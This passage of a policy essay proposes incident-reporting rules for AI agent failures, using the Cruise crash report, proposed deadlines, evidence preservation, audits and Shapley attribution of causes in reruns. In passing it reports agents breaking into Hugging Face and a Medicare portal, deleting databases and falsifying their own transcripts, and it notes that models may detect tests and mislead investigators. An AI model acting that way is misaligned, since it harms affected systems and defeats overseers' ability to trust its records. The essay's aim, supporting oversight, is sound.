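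The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator imposed. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agents' attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal fit it well. The deletion by Kiro may not, because the engineer's permissions allowed it and Amazon has not said whether the agent ignored any other limit.

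Hoefer noted that the practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. OpenAI could have reported its agents' improvised message board as a near miss in May or June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agencies also recommend tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. The voluntary practices therefore cover more incidents, and call for more analysis of their causes, than the state laws that carry penalties.

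The practices are also less clear about deployers. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though they "may also apply" to deployers. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. A company in Amazon's position, whose engineers used an agent on a live system, gets less guidance than a laboratory testing one.

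By mid-November the task force had softened its approach, advising federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news site. US pilots receive similar protection when they report their own mistakes. But a federal agency's promise not to punish a company would not by itself stop customers or state attorneys general from suing it.

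Federal and state reporting may eventually overlap. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, according to the statutory text reproduced by CounselStack.

### Cruise and the crash-reporting order

One US industry that uses AI already has a reporting duty. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. By 2023, a company had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning of them and update the report after ten days. The duty applied regardless of who was at fault, as long as the automated system had been on shortly before the crash. NHTSA extended the one-day limit to five days in 2025.

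A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 severely tested the order. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the report the company sent to NHTSA that day did not mention it. The report was on time but seriously misleading, because it left out the part of the event that Cruise's software had caused by moving the car again.

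Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive them. Employees had tried to show officials the full video in meetings, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. Those problems might explain a confused meeting, but they are a poor explanation for leaving the dragging out of a written report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

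Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. Losing its permission to operate hurt the company much more. California suspended its driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

The case shows that a legal duty can produce a prompt but dishonest report. The duty still mattered because it gave prosecutors a specific written statement to compare with the video. A crash on a city street also involves a victim, witnesses and a police investigation, so the dragging was harder to hide than many agent failures are.

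AI vendors also have less to lose, because they generally don't need a permit to run an agent. None of the three state laws makes a vendor's permission to operate depend on honest reports. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

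## A reporting system that separates the causes of an agent failure

Like device manufacturers, AI vendors usually investigate their own failures, but agent failures differ from device failures in other ways. A hospital may throw away a faulty pump, whereas an agent leaves a detailed record, and investigators can run it again with one condition changed. But an agent may affect people who have no connection to the company that ran it, such as the Philadelphia police, and who may not know that an AI was involved. Vendors also change their models often, so the version that failed may no longer be available when someone investigates.

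Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations for reporting laws in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the AI policy research organisation published in September 2026:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
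4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, which presumably means ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by trying out legal protection for them.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The list does not include a method for determining how much the vendor, the deployer and the model each contributed to a failure. To determine this, a regulator needs a separate account from each party and, in serious cases, experiments.

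### A trigger that ignores the cause

A company's duty to report an event should depend on what the agent did, regardless of who was at fault. Otherwise the company can avoid reporting by blaming a convenient cause, as the FDA's exception for user error sometimes allows.

A draft industry proposal already takes this approach. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to which member companies would report AI security incidents and some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the proposal's rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also defines incidents by their effects and includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

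A law could require a report when an agent enters, damages or exposes a system or data without permission, or takes another harmful action that is hard to undo. The event would also have to cause serious harm or be likely to cause it if it happened again. This second condition comes from the device rule, where a repeat is easy to imagine because a device such as an infusion pump always does the same job. An agent that deletes a cost-tracking tool today could be repairing a hospital's records next week, so the rule for agents should make the company consider what the same mistake would do anywhere customers commonly use the agent. Under that test, Amazon would probably have had to report the Kiro outage, even though few customers noticed it.

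As GovAI recommended, the duty to report should also cover tests and unreleased models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and an experimental model broke into the Medicare portal. Under the SAFE draft, a company's belief that an environment was simulated may explain an incident, but it doesn't excuse the company from reporting it.

In Australia, OpenAI's criterion for disclosure left out failed attempts. These are harder to handle because agents may make many of them, but vendors could report similar ones together each month. The regulator would have to publish those summaries, unlike the FDA, which kept device summaries out of MAUDE for about two decades.

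The reporting period should start when any employee learns of the event, as it does for devices. If an automated alert starts the period only when somebody reads it, a vendor can gain time by leaving alerts unread, but if the period starts when the alert is issued, the vendor may miss the deadline because of one warning among thousands of false alarms. A reasonable compromise would be to start the period when a person sees the alert, set a time limit for looking at serious alerts, and require the vendor to record who dismissed each one and why. With those records, an investigator could have seen why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

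### Facts first, cause later

| Deadline after learning of the event | What the company files | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A warning about what the agent reached and may have taken | The owner of the affected system |
| 4 working days | The known facts: times, model version, actions and harm | The regulator |
| 30 days | A fuller factual account, with a list of open questions | The regulator, with a public version |
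| 90 days | A finding on the causes, and planned fixes | The regulator, with a public version |

The last three deadlines resemble SAFE's, but SAFE's 90-day update concerns fixes, and its reporting rules would apply only to members. SAFE would have companies notify affected organisations "as soon as possible". According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. For break-ins, a fixed 24-hour limit would be better than "as soon as possible", which lets the company decide when to give notice, and OpenAI took 29 days to warn Services Australia.

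Companies should not be asked for a cause in the first two filings. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI named a motive that the outside researchers later disputed. A company that has publicly named a cause also has a reason to defend it. If the form does have a box for the cause, companies should be able to answer "not yet known" until the 90-day report, and even that report should remain open to correction.

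The final form should also allow several causes, because a single box would hide any overlap between them. Amoore cites a review of equipment failures in operating theatres that linked 43% to how staff had configured or set up the equipment, 37% to equipment that was unavailable when needed and 34% to malfunctions. These add up to 114%, presumably because some failures had more than one cause.

### Separate reports under one number

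No single company has all the evidence about an agent failure. Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS each held different evidence about the deletion of PocketOS's database, so a report from any one of them would have left out much of what the others knew.

Matias and Zhang (2026) made a broader case for independent reports in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October 2026 memo written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University about New York's reporting law. They argued that reporting should cover every company involved in deploying a model, and pointed out that developers of open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves, have difficulty observing incidents. They also criticised laws that decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, and proposed considering an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

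Vendors, deployers and injured parties should each file an account before reading the others'. If the hospital in Yakima had been required to write down what it saw before hearing from AECL, the company's assurance that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient would not have influenced that account.

The regulator would give all reports on one event the same incident number. This would avoid the problem in the FDA's files, where one event can appear as four records. The form should also ask how the reporter learned of the incident, because the two-list estimate of unreported failures assumes that neither party prompted the other to report.

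Deployers will need a form that takes minutes to fill in, since many will be like the hospitals that did not know they had to report. Matias and Zhang called for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A button in the agent's software could fill in the model version and the time, then send the report straight to the regulator. If the report went to the vendor first, as many hospitals' injury reports do, the regulator would again depend on the vendor to pass it on.

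Members of the public should be able to report too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. New York's law already provides for reports from the public. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. An outsider could supply the first two but would often struggle to supply the others.

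Injured parties cannot report an agent they can't identify. Vendors could attach a signed identifier, somewhat like a number plate, to the requests an agent sends to other systems. The vendor's network would have to add it, because an agent breaking rules might leave it off. The identifier would not help when somebody runs an open-weight model privately or an agent finds another route to the internet.

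### Evidence that the agent cannot change

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argued that existing reporting systems are inadequate for agents because they rely largely on public data. Such data leave out an agent's reasoning and browser history, which may be sensitive but can help to explain an incident. The SAFE draft would have members preserve instructions, transcripts, tool use, identities, permissions and credentials. These records answer different questions:

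| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour | Vendor |
| Instructions, including the vendor's own | What people asked for, and who wrote each part | Vendor and deployer |
| Permissions, and who set them | Whether the agent could have done less damage | Deployer, or the vendor for default settings |
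| Approval requests and replies | Whether a person agreed to the action and understood it | Vendor and deployer |
| Actions, results and their exact times | What the agent did | Vendor, deployer and the affected system's owner |

The record of approvals would have settled much of the dispute about Kiro, because it would show whether anyone approved the deletion.

Experimental evidence suggests that failures are harder to explain when the record omits the agents' instructions. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems and had AI tools look for the step that caused each one. With the full record, the best method that did not rerun the system found the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the instructions and other inputs, and to 17% with only the agents' outputs.

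The vendor must store these records outside the agent's reach, since agents falsified parts of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. The vendor's staff could also alter a record later. To guard against this, the vendor could compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and send it to the regulator the same day. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since then. Investigators would still need other records to check whether the original was accurate.

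Vendors should keep the records for at least a year. Anthropic took about eight months to report one of its cybersecurity incidents, and a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found it. After a serious incident, the vendor should keep the exact model in working order. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it for research. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but investigators should be able to run such a model in a secure environment.

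### When outsiders should investigate

Most reports will not need an independent investigation, but one should be compulsory if an agent causes serious harm, breaks into another organisation or deceives its developer. The regulator should also be able to order one when the vendor and the deployer give conflicting accounts of an important failure, because outsiders cannot resolve the conflict without evidence held by one or both of them.

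Investigators would have legal powers that the METR and Redwood researchers lacked, and would use them to choose the period they examine, question staff about missed warnings and run the model. They would also decide what to publish, after hearing the company's security concerns.

Such powers would also reduce the conflict of interest that Wijk and colleagues disclosed, because investigators could not lose future access for publishing a harsh study. Matias and Zhang called for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Those standards would still matter if investigators hoped to work for a vendor later. All vendors could pay for the investigators through a general fee, so that no team depended on the company it was examining.

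CSET recommended a permanent, independent agency to investigate significant incidents. SAFE, a voluntary exchange, would be weaker. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, its reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers, and no single vendor would control the findings. Reviews should be that broad, but SAFE could not compel a company to join or hand over evidence, and a company has less reason to do either the more it has to hide.

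### Audits and protection for early reports

Reporting rules need a check on companies that don't report failures. An auditor could compare a vendor's alerts, complaints and support requests with the reports it filed. If the vendor failed to report 10% of the serious events in its alert log, an auditor who checked 20 serious events at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. Reading random transcripts would work much less well. If one in a million contains an unreported incident, an auditor who reads 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of finding one.

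Alert logs contain only what the vendor's monitoring detected, so auditors should also test the monitoring, for example by planting simulated incidents. Audits make concealment riskier, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that auditors approved by regulators help detect false reports, and that negligent or deliberate misreporting be penalized.

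A company that reports on time should receive some protection from fines, and an honest first account that turns out to be wrong should carry no penalty if the company corrects it. The protection should not cover a report that leaves out something the company knows, as Cruise's did. A company that admits a failure after missing the deadline should get a smaller reduction in fines. GovAI's suggestion to pilot this protection is sensible because nobody yet knows how much leniency AI vendors need before they report more.

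### Rerunning a deletion

Reruns could help investigators work out how much each cause contributed to a failure. Suppose a travel agency asks its AI agent to "free up some space" on a server, and the agent deletes the live bookings database. The agency had given the agent broad permissions, and the vendor had replaced the underlying model a week earlier.

The investigator builds a copy of the server and runs the agent many times, changing the permissions, the model and the instruction. The clear instruction is to delete log files more than 30 days old and nothing else. These are the invented results:

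| Permissions | Model | Instruction | Runs in which the agent deletes the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Old or new | Clear or vague | 0% |
| Broad | Old | Clear | 2% |
| Broad | New | Clear | 12% |
| Broad | Old | Vague | 6% |
| Broad | New | Vague | 40% |

The last row describes the conditions of the accident, under which the rate was 40%. Narrow permissions would have reduced it to zero, the old model to 6%, and a clear instruction to 12%.

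So the vendor can truthfully say that the deletion could not have happened with narrow permissions. The agency can reply, also truthfully, that the new model made the deletion more than six times as likely. The vendor can then point to the vague instruction. The effects they attribute to these three factors add up to 102 points, although there are only 40 to explain. Much of the risk arises only when all three factors are present, so each calculation counts the same points again.

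The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the 40 points among the three risky factors. The investigator starts with narrow permissions, the old model and a clear instruction, then introduces the risky factors one at a time. How much each factor adds depends on which others are already present, so the investigator averages its contribution over every possible order.

For example, introducing broad permissions first raises the rate from 0% to 2%. Adding the new model raises it to 12%, and adding the vague instruction raises it to 40%. The factors therefore contribute 2, 10 and 28 points in that order. There are six possible orders:

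| Order in which the factors enter | Permissions | Model | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, model, instruction | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Permissions, instruction, model | 2 | 34 | 4 |
| Model, permissions, instruction | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Model, instruction, permissions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction, permissions, model | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| Instruction, model, permissions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **17** | **13** | **10** |

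The averages add up to exactly 40. Broad permissions contributed most, but the model and the instruction together contributed more than the permissions did.

#### Contribution and fault

These numbers measure how much each factor contributed to the risk, not who was at fault, because the reruns would be identical whoever was responsible for the broad permissions. If the agency chose the broad permissions against the vendor's advice, its choices account for 27 points and the vendor's new model for 13. If broad permissions were the vendor's default and the narrow option was hard to find, the vendor's choices account for 30 points and the agency's instruction for 10.

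Amoore applied a similar principle to faulty operating procedures. He classified a fault in the manufacturer's procedures as a device failure and a fault in the hospital's procedures as a failure of the hospital's infrastructure. For an agent failure, the investigator needs to know who set each permission and whether the other party had warned against it. A party may also contribute heavily to a failure without being at fault. For example, customers often give vague instructions, and a vendor that sells an agent to the public should expect them.

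The result also depends on which factors the investigator includes. Suppose the vendor had left out a step asking for confirmation before a deletion, and this step would have prevented every deletion in the reruns. Its absence was then as necessary to the accident as the broad permissions. If the investigator adds it as a fourth factor, the permissions and the missing step each contribute about 11.7 points, the model 9.3 and the instruction 7.3. Assuming the agency chose the permissions, the vendor's total rises from 13 to 21 and the agency's falls from 27 to 19. A vendor that ran the analysis itself could make the agency look mainly responsible just by not counting the missing step as a factor.

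For this reason, an independent investigator should hear from both sides and then choose the factors and the safer alternatives before anyone sees the results. The investigator should publish the raw rates as well as the averages, so that a reader who disagrees with the choice of factors can recalculate the shares.

Investigators could use the same method to test a fix. An AI vendor that adds a confirmation step, for example, could repeat the reruns and report the new rate. AECL, by contrast, claimed that a modification had made the Therac-25 far safer without knowing what had caused the overdose. GovAI's last recommendation is that somebody should check that companies carry out their fixes. This check would be more useful if the checker also had evidence that the fixes worked.

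### How well AI tools find the faulty step

Investigators who face thousands of pages of transcript will want software to find where things went wrong, a task researchers call automated failure attribution. Their tests mostly use systems in which several AI agents cooperate on a task and produce a wrong answer. The tool has to identify the agent that made the decisive mistake and the exact step where it happened.

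Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the task to five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a tool that traces how a mistake spreads from one step to the next, and tested it on the same collection of failures. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank steps by their wording. The table shows results for failures that arose naturally:

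| Test | Records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, five models | Long, about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five models | Short, about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Liao and colleagues | Long | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Short | 67% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record, with reruns | 67% | 33% |
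| Duan and colleagues | Full record | Not measured | 27% |

The tools do much better than guessing, which finds the right step in about 4% of long records, but they still get the step wrong in more than half of those records. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues reported for long records imply a sample of only 28 failures, so the differences between their five models may be due to chance. Newer models may do better.

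Reported accuracy can be much higher for failures that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 such failures. To make each one, the researchers replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error, so they knew exactly where the run had gone wrong. Duan and colleagues' program found the right step in 90.9% of the planted failures they used, but in only 27.1% of natural ones.

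The comparison exaggerates the effect of planting the errors. The planted failures averaged about six steps and the natural ones about 27, so the program had fewer wrong steps to choose from in the planted ones. It also had thousands of planted failures to learn from and fewer than 220 natural ones. But the results on planted failures are also a poor guide to how the program would do on new agents. When Duan and colleagues left an agent system out of the training data and tested the program on it, overall accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

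People don't always agree on the faulty step either. Chen and colleagues' experts scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to a failure, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might find it reasonable to start by writing code.

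In and colleagues argued that tests with a single correct answer therefore make the tools look worse than they are. They found that models asked several times often identified the different steps that experts had chosen. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to assigning blame, because a tool that returns one step may give a false impression of certainty when a failure has several reasonable explanations.

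Even the definition of the faulty step involves a judgment about responsibility, so a vendor could truthfully report different faulty steps for the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task, so they would blame the first agent. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

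An investigator can reasonably use these tools to decide which steps to read first and which factors to change in reruns. In one test, Duan and colleagues' program placed the faulty step among its top three choices 78% of the time, which would save a lot of reading. But no tool in the table shows whether the vendor or the deployer caused the failure. Even if a tool correctly identifies the step at which an agent deleted a database, the investigator still has to find out who gave the agent permission.

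### Cost, secrecy, liability and failed reruns

The first filings would cost little, but a full investigation could be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reruns would add to the cost. In the database example, running each of the four combinations with broad permissions 1,000 times would take 4,000 runs. The investigator could skip most runs with narrow permissions after confirming that the server refuses the deletion. Each extra factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors would produce 1,024. This is a good reason to reserve reruns for serious incidents and to test only factors that the evidence suggests.

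Vendors will also object that transcripts and models contain trade secrets. Investigators can work on the vendor's own computers, as Wijk and colleagues did, so the model never has to leave the company. The public report can omit confidential details if it identifies the conclusions that depend on them, as METR and Anthropic agreed for one of METR's reviews. A vendor has a stronger case for withholding a security flaw that others could exploit than the instructions it gave an agent. Transcripts may also contain customers' private information, which investigators should remove before publication.

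Liability is the hardest of these problems, because the evidence that explains a failure can also help someone sue. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, contrasts SAFE with the confidential reporting scheme for US aviation, which protects people who report their mistakes. Under the SAFE draft, regulators and injured parties keep their legal rights, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had kept. Companies might respond by keeping fewer records or staying out of SAFE. A legal duty to preserve evidence would prevent them from benefiting from either choice.

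IAPS suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. That would be reasonable if it means a report is not an admission of fault, but it would go too far if a vendor could avoid paying for a deleted database by reporting the deletion. Lawmakers could let courts use the factual record but not the investigator's percentages, since a jury might mistake a contribution of 17 points out of 40 for a share of the damages.

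Victims could also receive money before anyone settles the cause. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compared ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity in return for measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault fund would give vendors and deployers less reason to fight over the causal finding, but it might weaken their incentive to prevent failures. Charging vendors more for each incident they report would reward concealment, so their contributions would have to depend on something else, such as how much customers use their agents.

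Finally, a rerun may not reproduce the event. A model's output varies from run to run, websites change, and the vendor may have retired the model. Investigators can reduce these problems by replaying the recorded start of the original run and letting the agent continue from there. However, this tests only the agent's later decisions. A clearer instruction might have changed its earlier ones, so some reruns should start from the beginning.

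The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully. Matias and Zhang warned that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator can make the copied system as realistic as possible and check the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a low rate of deletions would still be weaker evidence than a high one.

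Harmless reruns do not rule out a fault in the model, just as AECL's tests did not rule out a fault in the Therac-25. If the agent deletes nothing in 100 runs, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the statistical rule of three. A fault that occurs on average once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns. If the reruns never reproduce a deletion that the server's logs confirm, the investigator should record its cause as unknown and publish the number of runs, so that the vendor cannot present the result as proof that its model was safe.
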